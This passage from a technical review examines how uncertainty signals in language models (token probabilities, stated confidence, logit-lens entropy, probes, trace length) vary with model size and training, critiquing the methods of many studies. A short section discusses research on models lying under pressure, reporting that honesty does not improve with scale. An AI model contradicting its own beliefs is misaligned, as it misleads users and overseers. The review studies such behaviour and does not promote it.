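Models of different sizes can also differ in precision, the number of bits used to store each weight. Quantization reduces this number so that a model fits on a smaller chip. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) tested three versions of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, on identifying dishes in 100 photographs. Each photograph was shown in its original form and with 18 kinds of damage, such as blur or low light. The table gives averages over these 19 conditions. Answer probability is the mean probability of the tokens in the answer.

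| Version | Accuracy | AUROC, answer probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 16-bit | 90.4% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 2B, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 7B, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Ferdous compares two 4-bit versions of different sizes and two 2-billion-parameter versions of different precision. Ferdous concludes that scale greatly improves answer probability as a signal and widens its lead over stated confidence from 0.19 to 0.29.

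That conclusion depends on starting from the 4-bit small model, in which quantization had already damaged the answer probability. At 16 bits, the small model's answer probability had an AUROC of 0.95, which was 0.03 below the larger model's and 0.39 above that of stated confidence. With this version as the starting point, the lead over stated confidence shrinks with size. This comparison isn't a clean test either, because the models differ in both precision and size, but it shows that much of the apparent gain from scale may be resistance to quantization. Testing the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would settle the question.

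The AUROCs are also imprecise because the models made few mistakes. The larger model got about 124 of 1,900 answers wrong, fewer than seven per condition on average, and many of them were on very dark or overexposed pictures. The stated-confidence result for the small 4-bit version covers only the 64% of replies that contained a number. Still, answer probability was clearly a better signal than stated confidence in all three versions, so this study gives no evidence that the best place to look for uncertainty changes from one version to another.

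### Familiar and invented names in the Bielik models

One signal inside the network does seem to change position with model size. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the models were asked who each of 126 athletes was. Of these, 42 were famous, 42 were real but obscure, and 42 were invented. The AUROCs below show how well each signal separated the famous names from the invented ones, so they measure how well it detects familiar names rather than correct answers.

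One of the signals uses the logit lens, a way of reading a middle layer as if it were the last. It applies the model's output weights $W$ to the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and computes the entropy of the resulting distribution over tokens:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell), \qquad H_\ell = -\sum_v p_\ell(v)\log p_\ell(v)$$

Low entropy at a middle layer means the network already favours a few tokens at that depth. Brzezinka also measured how widely activity is spread over the neurons of a layer. Each neuron's share $p_i$ is its squared activation divided by the sum of squared activations in the layer, and the effective number of active neurons is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. This number is 4 if four neurons are equally active and the rest are inactive. A second version uses the entropy of the same shares, and the table gives the better of the two for each model.

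| Signal | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Logit-lens entropy, best layer | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Spread of activity, best layer | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Probe, best layer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

First-token entropy shows no steady trend with model size. With 84 names, each value has a margin of error of about 0.1, so even the higher value at 11 billion parameters could be partly due to chance. The models also don't all use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which can change the first token of an answer.

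The AUROC of logit-lens entropy increased much more with model size. In the smallest model, the best of the 32 layers was the last, where the logit lens gives essentially the ordinary output, so its AUROC was almost the same as that of first-token entropy. In the larger models, the best layers were nearer the middle (the 35th of 60, the 27th of 40 and the 19th of 50), and entropy at these layers had a far higher AUROC than entropy at the output.

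These results call for caution, partly because choosing the best of many layers raises the score even when there's no signal. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the selection for the probe and the spread of activity, 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded about 0.70 to 0.74. The smallest model's logit-lens score is in that range. The 7-billion-parameter model is also unusual for the series, because its developers made it by cutting down a larger model and training it to imitate the original. Finally, a probe separated the names almost perfectly at every size, so the best location overall was always in the activations.

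Correctness followed a different pattern from familiarity. Out of 42 famous athletes, the number for whom all five sampled answers were right rose from 0 to 2, 10 and 19 as the models got larger. Allowing harmless omissions raised these counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33. The probe's scores for separating right from wrong answers about these athletes were erratic. The best score, 0.93 at 11 billion parameters, came from only 9 wrong and 33 right answers.

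Semantic entropy looked better, with AUROCs for correctness of 0.78, 0.83 and 0.87 in the three larger models. But these scores cover all 126 athletes, including the invented ones, and any answer that describes an invented athlete as real is wrong. The scores therefore still partly reflect how well semantic entropy detects unfamiliar names, rather than errors.

The Bielik models almost never expressed this doubt in words. Their 2,520 answers included one hedge and two refusals, both from the largest model. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma 4 12B often refused when given the same prompt. It refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones, and 7 famous ones. A smaller Gemma 4 model did not refuse in all five samples for any athlete.

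In Gemma 4, a signal that was only internal in the smaller model also appeared in the larger model's words. Bielik 11B is almost as large as Gemma 4 12B but showed nothing similar, so size alone can't explain the difference. Brzezinka attributes the difference to how the developers tuned the models, which seems likely.

### Lying and training compute

Honesty includes not contradicting one's own beliefs, as well as refusing to invent a biography. Ren and colleagues studied whether models contradict their own beliefs, and found that accuracy rose with training compute but honesty did not. This is good evidence that honesty doesn't automatically come with scale, but weaker evidence that scale makes models less honest.

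The MASK benchmark counts no lie when a model has no consistent belief, so comparing models by their raw rates of lying can be misleading. For example, if a small model has consistent beliefs on 60% of questions and a large one on 90%, and each lies on half of these, the small model lies on 30% of all questions and the large one on 45%. The large model looks less honest, although both are equally likely to lie when they have a consistent belief. Dividing each model's raw rate by the share of questions on which it has a consistent belief removes this effect.

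MASK also compares only what models say in different situations. The rate of lying could stay the same across model sizes while the signs of a lie appear in different places. For example, larger models might lie more fluently, but their activations might separate lies from honest statements more clearly. Testing this would require measuring several signals on the same lies in models of different sizes.

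### Which studies can detect a change of location

The table summarizes the size comparisons, including two from earlier sections. A study can detect a change in where signals appear only if it measured at least two locations in models of at least two sizes, preferably on the same answers.

| Study | Sizes | Locations measured | Change with size | Can it detect a move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sychev and colleagues | Qwen 1.5B and 72B | Answer token | Stronger, 0.70 to 0.77 | No, one location |
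| Mudgal | Four models, 0.36B to 1B | Mean token entropy, sampled answers | None reported | No, no AUROCs |
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | Whole reply, stated number, hedging, agreement | Hedging weaker, others generally stronger | Yes |
| Phalod | Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B | Option probability, P(True) | Both stronger | Partly, two sizes and some different answers |
| Ferdous | Qwen2-VL 2B and 7B | Answer span, stated confidence | Both stronger at 4 bits | Partly, two sizes |
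| Brzezinka | Bielik, 1.5B to 11B | First token, sampled answers, activations | Logit lens stronger, others without a steady trend | Yes, for familiar names |
| Carmichael | Several families, 124M to 14B | Middle layers, final layer | No consistent trend | Yes, for predicting text |
| Ren and colleagues | 27 models, by compute | Statements under pressure | Accuracy higher, honesty not | No, one channel |

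These studies give much stronger evidence that signals strengthen with model size than that the best location changes. In Qwen models, answer entropy, agreement, stated numbers and P(True) separated right from wrong answers better at larger sizes, although the improvement in stated numbers levelled off in Qwen3. Where researchers compared several locations, the best one by AUROC either stayed the same or changed for a reason that probably has little to do with the models' own uncertainty. The logit-lens result is the most interesting exception, but it comes from a single model family and concerns familiarity.

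None of these studies measured single-token, span-level and stated signals on the same answers across a wide range of model sizes. For standard-mode Qwen3, Tao and colleagues measured the whole-reply probability and the stated number, and lacked only a single-token signal. Their prompt made each model write its choice as a single letter after "Answer:", so the entropy at that letter would provide one.

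## How training changes the signals at a fixed size

Larger models have usually been trained differently too, so a difference between sizes may come from training rather than size. Comparing versions of a model with the same number of parameters avoids this problem.

### Base and instruction-tuned versions

Instruction tuning tends to make models look more certain. In the 30 models Zhang and colleagues tested, instruction-tuned models had higher token probabilities and stated higher confidence than base models. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026) includes two pairs of base and tuned models of equal size. The researchers gave every model the same plain-text prompt and recorded the probability of the correct option's letter. The table gives averages on MMLU-Pro reduced to four options, on medical exam questions, and on arithmetic.

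| Model | MMLU-Pro | Medicine | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.445 | 0.461 | 0.319 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 0.554 | 0.592 | 0.523 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, base | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, tuned | 0.522 | 0.570 | 0.559 |

Yax and colleagues call this average "accuracy", but it can rise without the model getting more questions right. Suppose the most probable of a model's four options is correct for 60% of questions. If that option has a probability of 0.5 and the other three share the rest equally, the correct option's probability averages 0.37. If tuning raises the top option's probability to 0.95, the average rises to 0.58 and entropy falls from 1.79 to 0.37 bits, although every answer stays the same. The gains in Qwen2.5 could therefore come from better answers, more concentrated probabilities or both.

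Instruction tuning hardly changed Qwen3.5, so the term does not refer to a single procedure with a predictable effect. Probabilities can also become sharper without becoming less informative, because the ranking of answers can stay much the same.

### Trace length after reasoning training

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) used the number of tokens in the trace as a signal, counting shorter traces as more confident. They tested four reasoning models of 32 billion parameters and two of 7 billion, all derived from Qwen2.5, on ten datasets with three confidence prompts.

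In each reasoning model, trace length and stated confidence had average AUROCs within 0.02 to 0.03 of each other. Devic and colleagues also put the two signals on the same scale and added them. In the 32B models, the sum beat either signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Trace length worked about as well when the prompt did not mention confidence.

Longer traces may accompany wrong answers because harder questions need longer traces and also produce more errors. To control for difficulty, researchers ran one 32B model on 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty. Among problems with similar ratings, trace length still separated right from wrong answers better than chance. However, GPT-4o's ratings may not match how hard the problems are for this model, so difficulty could still explain part of the result.

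The training algorithm could also have produced the signal. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, samples several answers to a question and reinforces the better ones. It divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. This could teach a model to write longer answers when it is wrong. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by length. The table gives AUROCs averaged over ten datasets.

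| Signal | Before | After GRPO | After Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.618 | 0.559 | 0.569 |
| Trace length | 0.558 | 0.585 | 0.591 |

Trace length improved as a signal at least as much without the length bias, so the bias can't be the whole explanation. The improvement is small, though, and nearly half of the Dr. GRPO gain comes from one dataset, TriviaQA. Trace length was somewhat informative before this training, with an AUROC of 0.667 on one dataset. The paper's claim that the signal is absent before reasoning training is therefore too strong for this model.

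The table shows that stated confidence was the better signal before reinforcement learning and trace length was the better one afterwards, although the model's size did not change. Most of the reversal came from stated confidence, which got worse on all ten datasets under both algorithms. Reasoning training does not always have this effect. Stated confidence was better on average in five of the six ready-made reasoning models than in the Qwen2.5 models they were compared with. The reasoning models had much more extensive training, and some of them learned by imitating the traces of other reasoning models.

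### The part played by high-entropy tokens

Devic and colleagues attribute the trace-length signal largely to "forking tokens", words at which the model's next-token entropy is high on average. Typical examples are "maybe", "wait" and "alternatively", after which the reasoning could change direction. For each dataset, they counted how often the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy appeared in each trace. The table gives average AUROCs for OpenThinker2 32B.

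| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.728 |
| Count of 50 forking tokens | 0.738 |
| Length and count combined | 0.739 |
| Probability of the whole sequence | 0.744 |
| Count of the best single token | 0.724 |

On TriviaQA, counting only the word "maybe" gave an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.810 for trace length. The researchers chose the best word for each dataset by its AUROC, so the 0.814 is slightly inflated. A reader can count these words without access to probabilities, so part of an entropy signal has become visible in the text.

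The evidence that forking tokens explain the signal is only correlational. A longer trace has more room for every common word, and the probability of a whole sequence also falls with length, so all five signals partly measure length. Adding length to the count raised AUROC by only 0.001, so the two are nearly interchangeable, but this doesn't show which one matters. Suppressing or inserting forking tokens would be a better test of the mechanism.

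### Whether reasoning improves stated confidence

A signal can also change without any training. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, used one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and varied how much it wrote before stating an answer and a confidence. They cut the reasoning off at a set number of tokens, and added "Wait," to make the model continue if it stopped early. For comparison, they computed semantic entropy from ten answers given without reasoning, which together used about as many tokens as a 200-token stretch of reasoning.

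| Questions and method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, stated confidence, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts, stated confidence, 200 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |
| Facts, semantic entropy | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematics, stated confidence, no reasoning | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics, stated confidence, 200 tokens | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, semantic entropy | 25% | 0.86 |

The results on facts are the most useful because accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement in AUROC is unlikely to come from a different set of errors. With only 126 of these questions, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.07 to 0.10, but the rise from 0.66 to 0.84 is large enough to take seriously.

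Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no usable internal estimate of its confidence and must write out alternatives to estimate its uncertainty. As evidence, they had GPT-4o-mini predict the model's answer from the reasoning alone. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.841, close to the 0.851 for the model's stated confidence.

This conclusion goes too far. The model was prompted to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and a published example includes the sentence "My confidence is high". The reader may only have detected confidence that the model had already stated. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they ordered the questions quite differently despite their similar AUROCs. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues also used interventions to find a stored confidence value in a model that had answered without a long trace.

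Reasoning seems to have helped the model express information it already had, at least for facts. This more modest interpretation fits the semantic entropy results better. The distribution of short answers already separated right from wrong answers before the model did any reasoning, but the model's stated confidence did not reflect this.

### Tracking accuracy or tracking concentration

Training can also target confidence directly. Yax and colleagues trained ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to predict, before answering, the probability they would give to the correct option. They added small trainable matrices to each frozen model (LoRA) and read the prediction from a linear probe at the end of the network. They tested the models on topics excluded from training.

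The probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with the actual probabilities. Before training, confidence stated in words had a correlation of 0.04. Comparing these figures does not isolate the effect of training, because one comes from a probe and the other from text.

The more interesting question is what the models learned to predict. For a question with $M$ options, Yax and colleagues distinguish

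$$\mathrm{Acc} = p(\text{correct option}), \qquad \mathrm{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy over the options. The second quantity, which they call output consistency, measures how concentrated the model's answers are. It has the same form as the first-token confidence of Gabriel and Wang. If a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.97 as the capital of Australia and three other cities 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01. If it gives Canberra the 0.97, consistency is still 0.88 but accuracy is 0.97.

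On held-out science and medical topics, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B on medicine, the correlations were 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

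Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test set used easy multiplications, and the training set included harder multiplications and easy sums. By contrast, a model tested on ophthalmology had trained on other medical specialties. When the researchers tested arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine, confidence again tracked consistency. Across individual questions, confidence tracked consistency more closely when the question was further from the training data.

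Consistency tracking also came first, appearing early in training on science and medicine and then staying stable. Accuracy tracking developed later and became almost perfect on the training questions, but it did not carry over to the held-out topics. The model seems to have memorized which questions it gets wrong.

When a model can't recognize its errors, the training objective should lead it to fall back on consistency. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to its top option on many unfamiliar questions, and that option is right on 80% of them. If nothing distinguishes the other 20%, predicting about 0.78 for all of these questions minimizes squared error. Predicted confidence then rises as the model's answers concentrate on one option, but it doesn't identify confident errors.

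In a second experiment, Yax and colleagues put the probe in the middle of the network. It still tracked consistency, so the earlier result was not just information leaking from the nearby output layer. But the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared. They suggest that accuracy tracking needs information from later layers, though a probe in the middle also leaves the model only half its layers to compute a prediction.

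These results help explain why the correctness probes of Cho and colleagues did well on TruthfulQA but badly on other datasets. The self-knowledge that transferred is closer to what Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty than to calibration, so it doesn't protect a user from confident mistakes.

### Teaching Gemma to state its doubt

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to make the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B reflect information already inside the model. Before training, its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554 on TriviaQA, while a probe in the middle layers reached 0.837. The researcher sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and turned the number of correct ones into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The researcher then trained the model on its most common answer to each question and this target.

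The preregistered plan kept only the questions on which the most common answer was correct. It failed, with AUROC falling to 0.509 and accuracy dropping from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%.

The researcher then repeated the training without the filter, a change that was not in the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on randomly shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so learning the format alone was not enough to produce this result. The main model now gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and it was right on 22.3% of the low-confidence answers and 77.1% of the high-confidence ones. Its accuracy was 49.7%, again lower than before training.

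The training targets count *correct* samples, which requires an answer key, although the paper presents this as distilling agreement among samples. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has perfect agreement and a target of 5%. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten-sample "self-consistency" and says the trained model recovered about 77.5% of it. That score seems to come from the same count of correct answers. If so, no one could use it as a signal without already knowing the answers. The experiment is better understood as training the model to predict its own accuracy and state that prediction.

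After training, stated confidence also scored higher than the 0.701 that token entropy had scored before training. But the trained model gave different answers, and the paper doesn't report token entropy for it, so it is unclear whether stated confidence had become the better signal or both signals had improved. The result needs replication because it comes from one model and one training run, with a fix devised after the planned test failed.

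### Training on the confidence tokens

Repeated sampling is not necessary for this kind of training. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, had models answer a question and then read the probability $q_i$ of each possible confidence value $i/N$, such as 0% to 100%. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training minimizes

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

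If the chance of a right answer is $r$, the expected loss is

$$r(1-r) + \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(r - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model does best by putting all its probability on the value closest to $r$. For a chance of 0.667, that value is 67%.

The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts, and tested them on it and four other datasets. Average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 in Ministral 8B, and from 0.378 to 0.287 in Qwen2.5 7B. The benefit was uneven across models and datasets, as Llama's ECE on HotpotQA dropped from 0.480 to 0.041 while Qwen's on GSM8K stayed at 0.13. The paper also reports higher AUROCs in all three models, so besides lowering their average confidence, the training made their confidence better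 at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Confidence priors in reasoning models

Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration, but the model learns only from what it writes during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of answers. The paper uses the term "confidence prior" for the distribution of confidence values a model states before reinforcement learning.

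If $f_i$ is the logit of a confidence value, $q_i$ its probability, $u_i$ its expected reward and $J$ the average reward, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial f_i} = q_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Training therefore pushes the model only weakly towards a value it rarely states, even when that value would get a much higher reward. Suppose the model has a 0.3 chance of being right and states its confidence as either 0.9 or 0.3. If it states 0.3 only 1% of the time, the push towards 0.3 is about 1/25 as strong as it would be if the model stated each value half the time.

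This can't be the whole explanation, because the loss in *ConfTuner* averages the same squared errors with the same weights and so has the same gradient. *ConfTuner* differs by computing the average exactly over all confidence values, whereas reinforcement learning estimates it from a few sampled answers. A value that never appears in those samples gets no direct feedback.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own correctness (1 or 0). If the model succeeds 60% of the time, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. Each target value appears equally often in training, and the model learns the reasoning only from correct answers. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B's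 stated confidence on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others.

| Training | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
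| CalibSFT, then that reward | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

Rewarding only correct answers barely changed how well stated confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC). Adding a reward for calibration raised AUROC on mathematics by a further 0.092. This gain is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that AUROC did not improve during training with that reward, which is part of its argument that a concentrated prior blocks learning. The prior seems to slow learning rather than prevent it.

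The added training used only mathematics problems. On the other benchmarks, CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE but lowered AUROC. The model became less overconfident, but its confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones less well. This resembles the finding by Yax and colleagues that supervised training taught the model about its accuracy on familiar kinds of questions. The full procedure did better, but it raised AUROC by only 0.056 on these benchmarks, compared with 0.144 on mathematics.

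### How large these effects are beside those of size

The effects of training are as large as many of the differences between model sizes. In the Qwen2.5 models that Tao and colleagues tested, the AUROC of stated confidence rose by 0.113 between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Added training raised it by 0.144 on mathematics in an 8-billion-parameter model. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it means that better stated confidence in a larger model could easily come from its training.

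The same problem affects changes in which signal is best. In Tao and colleagues' results for Qwen3, stated confidence went from 0.044 below token probability at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.037 above it at 4 billion, a shift of 0.081. GRPO shifted the gap between stated confidence and trace length by 0.086 in one 7-billion-parameter model. The two results compare different pairs of signals, but a reversal of this size is clearly possible without a change in parameter count.

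Training taught models to state low confidence on the kinds of questions they often get wrong, but recognizing a confident error on an unfamiliar topic was much harder. Larger models might be better at this. The experiments here can't rule that out because they did not vary size systematically.

Claims about the effect of model size are least reliable when they are based on chat or reasoning models whose developers used different post-training at each size. They are more reliable for base models such as Pythia, which are trained in nearly the same way at every size. Stated confidence is the hardest signal to study in base models, because they often don't follow the instruction to give a number.

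## What a fair comparison across model sizes requires

Even if two models differed only in size, the best place to look for uncertainty could appear to change without either signal becoming more informative. Suppose a small model is right on 50% of questions and a large one on 90%, and every answer from both has a token score of 0.70 and a stated confidence of 0.95. The token score is closer to accuracy for the small model, and stated confidence is closer for the large one. But because both signals are the same for every answer, neither helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones in either model.

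| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token score | ECE, stated confidence | AUROC, either signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Large | 90% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The token score and stated confidence are both constants, so neither separates right answers from wrong ones in either model. Yet the token score has the lower ECE in the small model, and stated confidence has the lower ECE in the large one. A paper could wrongly report this as uncertainty moving from the tokens to the words. The token score is 0.20 too high in the small model and 0.20 too low in the large one. The order of the two ECEs reverses once accuracy passes 82.5%, halfway between the two constants.

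The example is realistic. In the Qwen3 models that Tao and colleagues tested, average stated confidence seems to have stayed near 0.9 while accuracy rose from about 25% to 70%.

### Error rates and difficult questions

Reporting AUROC alongside ECE would show that the apparent move is not real. Researchers can also make the calibration comparison fair by recalibrating each signal first. They use a separate set of questions to measure how often each model is right at each value of the signal, then replace the value with that accuracy. Both constants would become 0.50 in the small model and 0.90 in the large one, and the apparent move would disappear.

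Some measures that look like measures of ranking also depend on the error rate. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested several uncertainty scores on reasoning models. The paper's own score, U-Lens, combines the mean token entropy of the reasoning with a reading of the activations at its end. Among answers of similar length, U-Lens had almost the same AUROC in Gemma 4 31B (0.684) and Magistral Small (0.683). Gemma answered 78.8% of questions correctly and Magistral 65.0%.

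The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many flagged answers are wrong, was 0.396 for Gemma and 0.532 for Magistral. This makes the score look much better in Magistral, but a random ranking would get about 0.21 for Gemma and 0.35 for Magistral, which are their error rates. Phalod also used the average error rate as a model answers a growing share of questions. This was 0.135 for Gemma and 0.244 for Magistral (lower is better), which makes the score look much worse in Magistral. Neither measure is suitable for comparing a signal between models with different accuracy.

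AUROC depends on which answers are wrong, though not directly on the share that are wrong. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a signal detects only whether a question is easy or hard. A small model gets 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones right, which gives the signal an AUROC of 0.80. A large model gets 95% and 85% right, and the AUROC drops to 0.64. The signal detects difficulty perfectly in both models, but difficulty predicts the large model's errors less well. If a second signal responded to the answer itself and stayed at 0.70, the best signal would appear to change with model size.

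This matters especially for stated confidence, which Kim and Kang's results suggest depends more on how answerable a question looks than on the answer. One remedy is to group questions by difficulty, measured by how often models outside the comparison get them right, and compute AUROC within each group. A stricter remedy is to sample several answers to each question and compare right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. A signal that depends only on the question then scores exactly 0.5. This test excludes every question whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and a large model may have many of these.

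### Response length

Response length can explain much of a signal's apparent success. Braun and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, graduate-level questions and olympiad mathematics, with 1,000 questions from each. The number of tokens a model generated distinguished wrong responses from right ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.70, depending on the model. On every benchmark, the median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one.

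To control for response length, they sorted each model's responses on each benchmark into ten equal groups by length, computed AUROC within each group, and averaged the results. The table gives means over the three models. TokUR makes small random changes to the model's weights and sums the resulting uncertainty over the tokens.

| Signal | AUROC, all responses | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
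| Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.677 | 0.626 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| P(True) | 0.567 | 0.556 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 |

TokUR fell from second to fifth in this table. The maximum was slightly ahead of the mean before matching and clearly behind it afterwards. The same reversal could appear between two models if length predicted errors well in one and poorly in the other. Someone looking only at the unadjusted figures might then conclude that the signal had spread from a single token to the whole response.

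Braun and colleagues also ran an experiment in which only length changed. They gave 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, to Gemma 4 and inserted a counting sequence ("1, 2, 3, ...") of up to 20,000 tokens as the model's reasoning. They checked that the model would still give the same answer. Summed scores rose with the length of the sequence. Averaged scores, including mean token entropy, moved towards the value for the counting text. The probability of the first token hardly changed.

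Counting is unusually predictable, so ordinary reasoning would probably affect the averages less. Still, if a larger model writes longer responses, a raw sum or mean is poor evidence of how certain the model is.

Length matching also has drawbacks. A long response may be a real sign of difficulty. If so, a user would want to use length as a signal, and the matched AUROC understates how well errors can be detected. Matching also leaves few errors in each group. Gemma 4 got 89% of its MMLU-Pro questions right, so each group of 100 responses contained about 11 wrong answers on average, and the groups of short responses probably contained fewer. Researchers should report AUROC with matching, without matching, and for length alone.

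Every model also needs the same limit on response length. Braun and colleagues excluded unfinished responses, and allowed 65,536 tokens for Gemma and Qwen but 32,768 for Magistral. The difference matters little for their main comparison, which is between signals within each model. In a comparison between models, a lower limit could exclude more of one model's longest responses, which are also the most likely to be wrong.

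### Tokenizers and incomplete probability lists

Models from different families can split the same answer into different tokens. Suppose two models each give "Canberra" a probability of 0.25. The first writes it as one token, with a negative log-probability of 2 bits. The second writes it as three tokens, with 2 bits on the first and almost zero on the other two. The sum is 2 bits for both models, but the mean per token is 2 bits for the first and 0.67 for the second, so the second looks more confident if we compare means.

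The simplest remedy is to compare models of different sizes that share a tokenizer. If that is impossible, the total probability of the answer text is safer than a mean over tokens. Multiple-choice questions reduce the problem because the answer is usually a single letter, but they also require the model to express less.

Incomplete lists of probabilities can distort entropy by different amounts in different models. Suppose one model spreads its probability equally over 100 tokens. Its entropy is 6.64 bits, but adding up the terms for only the five most likely tokens gives 0.33 bits. A second model gives one token a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each. Its entropy is 0.24 bits, and the five-token list captures all of it, so the two models look almost equally certain. If the first model spread its probability over 1,000 tokens instead, its five-token figure would fall to 0.05 bits,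 and it would wrongly appear more certain than the second.

Let $H_k$ be the sum over the $k$ listed tokens, $r$ the probability left over, and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. When some probability is left over, the full entropy must lie in the range

$$H_k + r\log_2\frac{1}{r} \;\le\; H \;\le\; H_k + r\log_2\frac{|V|-k}{r}$$

When $r$ is close to zero, the limits on entropy are close together and the list is enough to estimate it. This is presumably why 20 tokens sufficed for Phi-3.5-mini in Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's check. When $r$ is large, the list provides little information about entropy. A study of several model sizes should use the full vocabulary where possible. Otherwise, it should use the same $k$ for every model and report each model's average $r$.

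### Tied confidence values

Models often state only a few distinct confidence values, so how ties are treated can decide which signal looks better. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3 32B to classify 872 film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used eight different values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

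They evaluated signals with the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows a model's accuracy on the answers that remain after it rejects a given share, starting with the least confident. A signal with eight values gives only a few points on this curve, so the area under it depends on the interpolation method. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between points, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy constant until the next point. The table gives averages over four classification datasets.

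| Signal | Area, linear | Area, stepwise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 |
| Stated confidence, mean of four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 |

Switching from linear to stepwise interpolation drops agreement among samples from first place to last and puts single-sample stated confidence behind token probability instead of ahead of it. If one research group tested small models with one convention and another tested large models with the other, a reader comparing their results could wrongly conclude that the ranking changes with model size.

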